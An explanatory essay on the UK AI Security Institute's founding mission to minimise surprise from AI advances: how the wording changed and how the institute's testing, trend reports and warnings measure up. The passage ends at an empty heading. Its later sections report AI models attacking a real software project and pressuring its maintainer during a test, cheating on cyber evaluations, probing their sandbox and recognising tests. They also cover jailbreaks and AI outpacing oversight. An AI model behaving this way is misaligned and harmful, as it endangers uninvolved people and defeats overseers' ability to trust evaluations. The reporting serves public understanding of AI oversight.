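# The UK AI Safety Institute's mission "to minimise surprise" from AI advances

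## What the government said, and what became of the wording

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government. Its staff test the most capable AI systems, often before release, and tell ministers and allied governments about the risks they find. The government founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from AI advances that were "rapid and unexpected".

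The institute's mission on GOV.UK, the government's website, is now "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI" rather than "to minimise surprise". The institute stopped mentioning surprise in its descriptions of itself some months before ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

### From taskforce to institute

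The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a start-up unit that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023. It was first called the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, according to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), a report in the trade publication Civil Service World. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June, and the taskforce was renamed in September. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth recalled that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had only one AI researcher in June 2023.

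Sunak announced a permanent institute on 26 October 2023. It launched on 2 November, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. At the summit, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on AI safety. Eleven countries and the leading AI companies also agreed to work together on safety testing.

The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Two of the Taskforce's jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, remained with DSIT, which left the institute with the safety research and testing. The Taskforce had started with £100 million. The government promised to fund the institute at the 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

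### "Minimise" or "prevent"

The mission comes from the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which UK ministers presented to Parliament as command paper CP 960. Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, stated the mission in the foreword, which opens by comparing the release of ChatGPT to the launch of Sputnik. The first paragraph of the section "Mission and scope" repeats her sentence word for word.

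In both places, the government went on to say that the institute would do this by developing "sociotechnical infrastructure", meaning tools and methods that address both the social and technical sides of AI, so that governments could understand the risks and govern the technology. "Mission and scope" then gives the government's three reasons: AI developers test their own systems to no common standard, some tests touch on national security and need secret knowledge that only a state holds, and ministers need to understand AI to regulate it well. A little further on, the government said more plainly that the UK and the world should not be "caught off guard" by progress at the frontier of AI.

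Two other official texts published on launch day differ in their wording of the mission. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, repeated the mission with "minimise", while the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, used "prevent". The next day, Markson put the "prevent" version in quotation marks, and a press officer's paraphrase began to circulate as the original wording.

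"Minimise" is the wording to cite, because it appears in the document that ministers laid before Parliament and in a minister's letter to a parliamentary committee, while the press release only describes the mission in passing. The wording predates the January 2024 update that GOV.UK records for the web version of the founding paper. Donelan's letter already had "minimise" on 2 November 2023, and the UK government's print version has it too, so officials did not soften it from "prevent" afterwards. The verb matters because a promise to minimise surprise, unlike a promise to prevent it, can be kept even if some surprises occur.

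### What the institute was to do

The government gave the institute three functions under this mission: evaluating advanced AI systems, driving research on AI safety, and getting information to the people who need it.

The founding paper uses "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably for the cutting edge of the technology at a given time. In practice that mostly means large general-purpose models of the kind behind ChatGPT, though the government also put narrow systems in scope where their potential for harm is high. An evaluation, in the paper's definition, is a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties: what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The UK government set four priorities for the first round:

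- "dual-use" capabilities that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon
- effects on society, among them manipulation, biased outputs and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of the safeguards that developers build into their systems
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving an operator or making copies of itself

The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, describes how this works in practice. The method that takes the fewest resources is a set of questions on, say, chemistry or hacking. The model answers them, and a second model marks the answers against a rubric that human experts wrote. For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the testers supply software tools and set a problem, often a "capture the flag" exercise in which the agent must find an item hidden in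 a target computer system. Specialists also try to get dangerous help out of a model, a practice known as red teaming. The slowest method, the uplift study, compares how well people do a task with the AI and with existing tools such as internet search.

The institute was piloting these methods in tiers. The first was a quick automated round that took one to two weeks, including the write-up. If it produced "concerning or surprising findings", the testers did a second round with more manual work, and a large jump in capability led to a third that could last several weeks. These tests are better at showing what a model can do than what it cannot, because a determined user with better prompts, extra tools or further training may get more out of the model than the testers did. In the institute's founding paper, the government had warned that evaluations might never find the limits of a system's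 capabilities. It still expected them to serve as an "early warning system" for some of the most serious risks, and that expectation is the main link between the testing and the mission.

Under the second function, research, the government listed work that companies and universities were neglecting, such as tools for checking whether a developer complies with regulation and ways to close the "evaluation-capability gap", its term for testers underrating what a system can do. The third function, information exchange, was a response to governments, academics and the public knowing much less than the companies. The institute would share its results with policymakers, regulators and other countries. It might also act as a trusted go-between where competition law or commercial secrecy keeps companies from talking to one another.

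### What it could not do

According to the founding paper, the institute is not a regulator and does not write regulation. It does not declare any system "safe", and it takes no responsibility for decisions to release one. A year later its director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, made the same point in *Our First Year*, writing that the tests are not "government safety certificates".

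Access was voluntary as well. The leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce "priority access" to their systems, and in the founding paper the government said only that it would seek the same for the institute. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on strains in AI governance, notes that ministers created the institute without legislation and that it has no power to compel a company to disclose anything, to change a model or to hold one back. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung had written of government plans to put the organisation on a statutory footing, but the 2026 paper still describes a body without those powers. A company could therefore keep an advance to itself, which makes it harder for the institute to minimise surprise.

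### How the wording changed

The sentence stayed in use for the first few months. The AI Safety Institute put it near the top of its jobs page in January 2024, above adverts for people to lead its work on cyber misuse and loss of control.

In a May 2024 progress report, Hogarth gave the institute's goal as measuring "risks at the frontier" and described its core work as building the capacity to assess risks empirically, so that policymakers are informed. A month later a job advert, DSIT's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024), described the mission as a push for "safe and responsible development and deployment of AI". Neither text mentions surprise. Both predate the July 2024 general election, so the wording began to change under the government that had written the original sentence.

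The earliest dated use of the successor wording is in *Early lessons*, from 24 October 2024, which gave the institute's mission as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". Ilott and Leung repeated it on 13 November with "advanced" in place of "frontier". The wording still varied, and an advert from the same month for a post on the testing team described the institute's "core mission" as developing and running evaluations.

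The institute's GOV.UK page still had the line about minimising surprise in November 2024, as shown by a copy preserved as Policy Commons' *AI Safety Institute*. For some months, then, the institute had one official mission on the government's website and a newer one on its own. The newer wording, the "empirical understanding" version, also appears in a profile of the institute on the funding database GrantForward. The profile was last modified on 12 February 2025, two days before the institute was renamed, and uses the old name.

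So the replacement wording came into use between January and late October 2024, at least sixteen weeks before the institute changed its name. The change is hard to date more precisely because the wordings used in May and June could have been individual writers' passing descriptions. The government does not seem to have announced the change.

### The new name and the present mission

Peter Kyle, Technology Secretary in the Labour government, announced the name AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, put national security and crime at the centre of the institute's work. The institute would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, mount cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and it would set up a criminal misuse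 team with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, and added an instruction to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". None of these texts mentions the 2023 mission.

Kyle presented the change as one of name only. The press release quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", and in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name fitted the priorities the team had always had. That is partly right, since the founding paper put both safety and security in scope. But it also listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would evaluate, and the remit did narrow there.

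The wording of the mission then changed again slightly. The earliest dated text with the present version is the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* of 6 May 2025, which replaces "empirical" with "scientific" and "the safety of advanced AI systems" with "the risks posed by advanced AI". *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a briefing from the technology industry's trade body, techUK, described the mission as "refined". The older phrase "empirical understanding" still appeared in one of the Institute's 2025 job adverts, alongside its new name, and in its *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* advert in early 2026.

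The 2023 mission lapsed long ago, but it is easy to mistake for the current one. GOV.UK closed its entry for the old organisation on the day of the renaming but left the pages up, and the AI Safety Institute page and its *About us* still have the line about minimising surprise in the present tense. The institute itself made the opposite mistake in its research agenda, where staff wrote that it "was set up to" equip governments with a scientific understanding of AI risks. That was among the reasons in the founding paper, but the mission ministers gave the institute in 2023 was to minimise surprise, for humanity as well as for the UK.

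In July 2026 the Prime Minister broke up DSIT, and responsibility for the institute passed to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall AI strategy. The mission's present wording was on GOV.UK before the move and did not change. The AI Security Institute's *About* page still places the institute in DSIT, and lists more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Henry de Zoete, a former adviser to the Prime Minister on AI, is now director, and Hogarth is still the chair.

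## What "surprise" means as a goal

The Institute aims to minimise surprise from "unexpected advances" in AI, but an unexpected advance is surprising by definition, so it is not obvious what the Institute can minimise. The goal could mean forecasting, so that fewer advances are unforeseen; early warning, so that the government learns of them sooner; or preparedness, so that they do less damage whether or not anyone predicted them.

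A government can be good at any one of forecasting, early warning and preparation, and bad at the other two. Suppose a company trains a model that can break into hospital computers, years before most experts thought it possible. A good forecaster would have given this a fair chance of happening. With good early warning, testers would find the ability before release and tell the health service in time to fix its systems. A well-prepared health service would cope even if it first heard of the model on the day of the attack, because it would have backups and a practised way of working on paper.

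### The founding paper's phrases

Ministers did not say which they meant, and their wording suggests different meanings. Donelan called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and wrote that people had been surprised by progress in a technology they had created. That sounds like a complaint about forecasting, as does the end of the foreword, which quotes Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead and adds that we can see further today.

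The aim that Britain and the world should not be "caught off guard" is broader, because it covers preparedness as well as warning. Someone who expects burglars but leaves the door unlocked is still caught off guard. In the same sentence, the government called the field "highly uncertain", which suggests it was not relying on prediction.

The clearest of the phrases is "early warning system", which the government hopes evaluations will provide. A test can find an ability only once a model has it, so testing is not forecasting, but it can still reveal the ability before the public gets the model or a criminal discovers what it can do.

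The practical plans for the institute fit early warning best. The UK government wanted the institute to give it up-to-date information from the frontier of AI, partly through a Central AI Risk Function in DSIT. It did not ask for published forecasts. The institute contributed to preparedness mostly indirectly, by researching safeguards and giving technical support to the departments that would have to respond.

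The goal has a close forerunner in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), which said that technical progress had "surprised" governments and that new applications had caught them "off-guard", and proposed early warning systems. The overlap may only reflect how people in AI policy talked at the time. The paper's scheme was also more modest than the institute's. Governments would track research papers, benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), computing power and products already on sale, without privileged access to companies' systems, whereas the institute was to look at models before release.

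### Sputnik and DARPA

The United States had already given a government agency a similar goal decades earlier. It set up the agency now called DARPA, which funds high-risk military research, in February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. According to DARPA's *Strategic Vision*, an archived web page, the agency's original mission was to prevent technological surprise, and the aim of creating surprise for America's adversaries came later. DARPA now describes its mission as "to create and prevent technological surprise for our national security".

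According to *The Sputnik surprise*, a page of DARPA's official history, American and Soviet satellite plans were well known before Sputnik, but many Americans never imagined that the Soviet Union would get there first. Matt Turek, a deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, gave a different account in *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview at the think tank CSIS. He said the surprise was the size of the payload, which implied that a Soviet rocket might be able to carry a nuclear weapon.

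On either account, a better forecast of satellites would not have helped much, because Americans already expected satellites but misjudged what would follow from them. ChatGPT was perhaps a Sputnik moment in this sense. Companies were deploying large language models before it came out, and much of the shock was at how fast people adopted it.

DARPA tries to prevent surprise by developing new technologies before others do, with a budget of $4.3 billion in the 2026 financial year. The institute studies what other people have built, on a small fraction of that money. DARPA also serves one country, while the institute's mission is to spare "humanity" surprise, which leaves no room for surprising adversaries. The institute's mission resembles DARPA's but is not known to derive from it. Donelan's foreword mentions Sputnik but not DARPA.

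Others later connected the institute with strategic surprise. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), which proposed an allied AI defence programme, credited Britain and the United States with pioneering the kind of institution that could assess such threats. But it was partly concerned with hostile states whose AI might look nothing like Western companies' products, and testing those companies' models would not reveal such AI.

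### Why governments are surprised

The fullest recent treatment of the question is by Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, published by the Hoover Institution at Stanford University. From earlier reviews of military and intelligence failures they draw four conditions that contribute to surprise:

- An adversary hides its intentions, as Russia did when it disguised preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises.
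- Analysts see the signs but assume the event will not happen, as American analysts did before the Tet Offensive of 1968.
- Leaders are busy with current events and neglect unlikely ones, such as a pandemic before COVID-19.
- Information does not reach the people who need it, as before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

Apart from deception, these are all failures to use information that somebody already had. Riekhof and Lin explain the surprise over DeepSeek in the same way. The Chinese company's release of its R1 model in January 2025 shocked policymakers in Washington but not most AI researchers, who could follow China's progress through papers, patents and commercial activity. Officials did not talk to those researchers often enough. China watchers had also failed to imagine that engineers cut off from the best chips would write software to get more out of the chips they had.

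This is encouraging for a body like the institute, which puts technical staff inside government, but it also shows the limits of testing. A technology can surprise people long after its invention, through new uses, rapid spread or side effects that take years to appear. Riekhof and Lin think unplanned uses and their long-run effects may now be the greater risk. Their example is the hobby drone, which soldiers in Ukraine used to spot for artillery and carry grenades. No laboratory test of the drone would have revealed those uses. In 2023, the British government planned for some of these later surprises, with incident reports and data on how people use AI systems after release.

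Riekhof and Lin also argue for preparedness in its own right, quoting the investor Warren Buffett: "Predicting rain doesn't count; building arks does". They want governments to rehearse response plans and settle in advance who will speak to the public. They add that leaders who failed to act can blame a failure of early warning instead.

Condoleezza Rice, who was US national security adviser during the September 11 attacks, named three lessons from them at a Hoover event in June 2026. According to Stanford University's *New Stanford lab asks, what could catch us off guard?*, she said officials did not know what they were looking for, agencies did not share what they had, and nobody had a plan for the day after. These correspond to failures of forecasting, early warning and preparedness.

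### Why AI advances are hard to foresee

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a further difficulty, specific to AI. The paper came from the AI company Anthropic some months before ChatGPT was released. A language model learns by predicting text, and its average error falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). These curves, called scaling laws, are regular enough for companies to plan investments around them.

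Skill at a particular task can improve abruptly as models get larger. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8% right and the 175-billion version 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting overall performance and skill at one task to predicting the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than any one day. They also point out that people can ask a model anything, so an ability may go unnoticed until somebody tries it.

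Researchers disagree about how real the jumps are. The usual term for them, "emergent abilities", is associated with a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues. In a well-known 2023 reply, summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps might be a mirage caused by how researchers score the tests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, explains the mechanism with a simple formula. A model's underlying skill is *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, where *s* is its scale, and the model passes a test only when *z* is above a fixed threshold. Skill rises steadily with scale, but the result changes from fail to pass at a single point.

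That cannot be the whole explanation, because some jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) rescored multiple-choice exams by the probability that a model gave to the right answer. Performance still rose sharply only once the model's training error had fallen below a certain level. Chance also plays a part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models trained from different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. The results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once, though only in small models.

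The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) does not settle the dispute. In one of its examples, models got sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A change in how people use a model can therefore be enough to produce a sharp improvement.

The dispute over scoring matters less to a public body than it might seem. Breaking into a computer is itself pass or fail, so a model's skills can improve steadily and it can still suddenly become able to do it. But if the underlying skill does rise smoothly, testers can track it by recording how many steps of an attack a model completes, not just whether the attack succeeds. They would then see when a model was getting close to success, which is a reason to favour early warning over long-range prediction.

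The broad trend in AI progress is easier to predict. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale and finds the best models improving by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Forecasts of particular milestones have been much less accurate and have mostly underestimated progress. AI has been surprising experts for more than a decade, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites a 2021 contest where professional forecasters underestimated progress on two benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI reached that level in July 2025. The same people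 were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

More recent forecasts have become outdated just as quickly. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found nearly all too slow. He had expected AI to score 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% in September 2026.

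AI progress can also be slower than forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found progress running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Anyone who had relied only on that scenario would have been surprised by how slow progress was.

### Putting a number on surprise

Surprise can be measured in bits, a unit from information theory, although the founding paper contains no such measure. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p* and the event happens, the surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits. An event given a 50% chance scores 1 bit, and an event given 5% scores 4.3. By this measure, the Olympiad result was a surprise of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the specialists.

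The score must also count events that don't happen, at log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) each. Otherwise, a forecaster could score a perfect zero by giving every event a probability of 100%. Three forecasters might, for instance, assign probabilities to 100 possible AI advances, 20 of which happen within a year.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 20% for every advance | 0.72 bits |
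| Discerning | 80% for 20 advances, of which 16 happen; 5% for the other 80, of which 4 happen | 0.37 bits |
| Overconfident | the same two groups, at 99% and 1% | 0.54 bits |

The cautious forecaster is calibrated, meaning that things given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, but cannot tell one advance from another. The overconfident forecaster is specific, but eight bad misses greatly raise their score. Only the discerning forecaster is both calibrated and specific, and has the lowest score.

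Even a low score can mislead. "AI will improve next year" scores near zero because it is almost certain to come true, so the questions have to name an ability, a level and a date. An advance that nobody thought to list gets no score, although it may be the most surprising of all. The formula also doesn't account for harm, so a mathematics medal and a new nerve agent that were each given a 5% chance both score 4.3 bits.

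### Who is to be spared

Whether an advance is a surprise also depends on who you ask. Amy Zegart, who helped found the Hoover group that published Riekhof and Lin's paper, said the lesson of DeepSeek was that "surprises are not surprises to everybody", Stanford University reports. Riekhof and Lin call a surprise strategic only if it catches a decision maker responsible for policy. By that standard, a secret briefing is enough to prevent strategic surprise. A minister who has been told that a forthcoming model can help design a nerve agent will not be surprised when the model is released, but hospitals, the public and other governments may be.

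The 2023 mission set a higher standard because it covered surprise to "the UK and humanity". The UK government promised to share the institute's findings widely, but only "appropriately", and with other countries where it could do so safely and securely. This caution is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon may help someone build one. But it makes surprise much easier to prevent for ministers than for humanity. The institute could wait to publish until a company has fixed the weakness, but the public would then learn of it too late to be warned.

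Developers usually know about a new model first. Whittlestone and Clark feared that if the gap between what companies and governments know kept growing, AI products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried, badly informed laws. But Zelikow and colleagues observe that when technology speeds up, its pioneers are often the most surprised by what people do with it.

### Surprise and safety

An institute could minimise surprise without preventing harm. It could correctly predict an AI-assisted attack and brief ministers in good time, and the attack could still happen because nobody acted. Experts had warned of a global pandemic many times before COVID-19, and the warnings did not stop it. In the founding paper, the government defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harm. Of those three, minimising surprise guarantees only some of the understanding.

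Good news can also be a surprise, as penicillin was. So was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's AI, Claude, completed in November 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. A theorem about prime numbers is harmless, but the proof alarmed Yudkowsky because methods that work this well on mathematics might also work on building more powerful AI. A harmless surprise can therefore matter to a safety body, as a sign that more dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than it estimates.

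## Whether the institute has reduced surprise

The institute does not appear to have published a measure of surprise. Looking back on the first year, Ilott and Leung counted the models their staff had tested. The posts listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, which run to late October 2026, cover test results, tools and partnerships, but none is meant to measure surprise.

Judging the institute by forecasting, early warning and preparedness is therefore an outsider's test that nobody in government agreed to. It depends on cases with public dates, where one can ask what people knew beforehand, who heard about it and when, and what they did next. Even a good record would not prove that the institute reduced surprise, because nobody can observe how surprised Britain would have been over the last three years without it.

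### Staff and early testing

In June 2023 the department had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser to the Secretary of State. Eleven months later the institute had, by its own account, over 30 technical researchers. Its website now gives a figure of over 100 technical staff, which may be a broader category. By 2024 its advisory board also included a deputy national security adviser and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. This growth is a real gain, because a government with one AI researcher could hardly have given itself early warning of anything technical, but it doesn't show whether the warnings were any good.

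Some people who wanted to learn from the institute have had to wait. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier, for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and that the institute had then offered a date when the MPs would be away.

The institute was testing models before release by February 2024, and it evaluated 16 models in its first year. That total seems to include models already on sale, such as those in an April 2024 exercise. The institute and its American counterpart jointly tested two models before release, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They published their reports on 19 November and 18 December 2024, when customers were already using both models, so the public could not have known the results before release, although the governments could have.

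Testing has been most directly useful on safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. In April 2024 the institute found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around safeguards, worked on leading models. By September 2025 it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find such weaknesses. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes a voluntary arrangement in which the companies give the testers deep access to their systems. A company that hears of a weakness from a government tester can try to fix it before a criminal finds it, which is early warning in the founding paper's sense. But the best-defended systems could still be broken in February 2026, when the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against them.

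The institute has also made at least one good forecast. In May 2024 Hogarth wrote that AI agents might soon help a malicious person carry out actions in the real world, whereas earlier models had mainly supplied knowledge. He gave no probability and said he was unsure what agents could do by the end of 2025, so nobody can score the forecast in bits. The institute's staff were already acting on this concern by building tests of whether a model could carry out a cybercrime from beginning to end.

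The institute had those tests ready when models gained the ability. In early 2026 it ran seven models on two "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model has to string together many steps of an attack. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better on such simulations than earlier models, and soon afterwards OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of them from end to end. Outside the institute, Claude Mythos prompted crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Either the forecast had not reached the people who run the financial system, or they had not made a plan in response to it.

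### Measuring the trend

The institute has to measure trends to warn ministers about next year's models, and it has published three main pieces of work on trends.

In December 2025, two years after the government promised to keep the world from being caught off guard, the institute released its first public overview of where AI development was heading, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report pooled two years of the institute's own evaluations. Because the institute had run the tests throughout, it could compare models more consistently than someone combining the scores that companies choose to publish.

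In May 2026 the institute published work on how fast AI is getting better at hacking without human help. Its staff tracked the length of the narrow cyber tasks that the best models could complete on their own. Researchers usually measure length by the time a skilled person would need. The staff then calculated the doubling time, which is the number of months it takes for that length to double.

*AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of task models can complete had been doubling every eight months, that with newer models the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Over two years, task length grows 8-fold if it doubles every eight months and about 28-fold if it doubles every five. Someone who had planned on the eight-month figure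 would have expected models less than a third as capable, by this measure, as the five-month figure implies.

The institute was itself surprised, and said in May that recent models had exceeded its previous trends. It failed to forecast the acceleration but succeeded in giving early warning, because it noticed the change within months and published the finding.

The institute has been open about weaknesses in its measurements. Evaluators usually cap the computing power a model may use on a task, and in mid-2026 the institute showed that raising the cap changes both how capable a model looks and how fast frontier AI seems to be advancing. Some earlier results may therefore have been too low. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that gets the answer in a way the testers did not intend can look more skilful than it is. There is no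 reason to think these opposite errors cancel out.

In the third piece of work, from July 2026, the institute measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. It matched recent open models with older closed ones of similar cyber performance and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

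The time it takes open models to match closed ones has shrunk by about a third, which is probably the most practical warning the institute has published. When its testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the company can still restrict who uses it, but nobody can once an open model has the same ability. The time between the two is roughly how long hospitals and banks have to prepare.

Open models seem to be about as far behind closed ones in ability as before, even though the lag in months has shrunk, because all models are improving faster. If the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every eight months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that the best closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open ones can. If it doubles every five months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.7 to 2.6 times as long. This is a rough calculation, since the two studies may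 not have used the same tasks.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the institute was surprised when AI agents in one of its own routine cyber evaluations took what it called sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute's October 2026 account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's systems rely on. The testers had given the model internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

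The institute already knew about the general danger. In March it had released a benchmark for whether agents can break out of a "sandbox", the sealed environment meant to contain them. In April it described putting an agent in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the staff's precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name and the identity of one of the people running it. But Mythos 5 did not have to break out, because the connection was open. The staff had studied how an agent might escape, but were less prepared for what one might do with access they had given it.

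After the incident, the institute replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. The institute also turned the incident into a standing evaluation. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Three days later it described new security measures for its tests and the work still to do.

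The incident counts against the institute if the standard is forecasting or preparedness. In its favour, the institute told the public within about three months, and other developers' models now face the same test. An organisation that looks for dangerous behaviour will sometimes find it in a form it did not expect. It is better for this to happen in a test than in real use, such as at a bank, but this test involved people who had not agreed to take part.

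### The letter to the Prime Minister

The institute gave its most prominent warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told Burnham that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They said they believed this but were "highly uncertain" about it. Burnham had the letter published the next day and quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the Prime Minister.

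They were concerned mainly because AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. They wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the letter's evidence. Anthropic had reported, either to the institute or publicly, that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

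The letter also reports that when the institute's staff tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the model suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. This matters because the whole early-warning system depends on tests, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test can make the results falsely reassuring.

Burnham acted on the letter at once. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Downing Street said in the same announcement that frontier models were advancing "much faster than anyone expected".

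That phrase could be read as an admission that the mission had failed, because the government was still surprised after building an institute to minimise surprise. Three years earlier, around the time of the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* had said much the same, that the abilities of frontier AI "have appeared faster than we expected".

But the phrase is not literally true. A few forecasters had expected progress at least this fast, including Lifland and Kokotajlo, whose scenario predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred. The phrase is also a convenient excuse for being unprepared. And since most professional forecasters also underestimated the pace of progress, it is not much of a criticism of the institute in particular.

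Whether the warning was early depends on the danger. No AI system is known to have escaped human control by improving itself, so the letter's warning about that danger came before any known harm. An earlier sign came on 12 October, when the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated publicly that progress had outpaced several of the practices for overseeing frontier systems. Burnham could have acted on that seven weeks before the letter, and may have started to, having promised work on standards at the United Nations in September.

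The letter came too late to help with cyberattacks. In the last week of November, an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. He also said the authorities had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The institute had published its figures on accelerating cyber ability in May, but it was only after the attack that Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's defences and promised to consider whether new cyber security rules should cover government services.

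The letter is therefore weak evidence of foresight, but good evidence that the institute can give a warning that a Prime Minister will listen to. Britain had no body to do that in early 2023. The attack on the DWP suggests that the real problem was a lack of preparation, which the institute could only help with indirectly.

### The cryptographic discoveries

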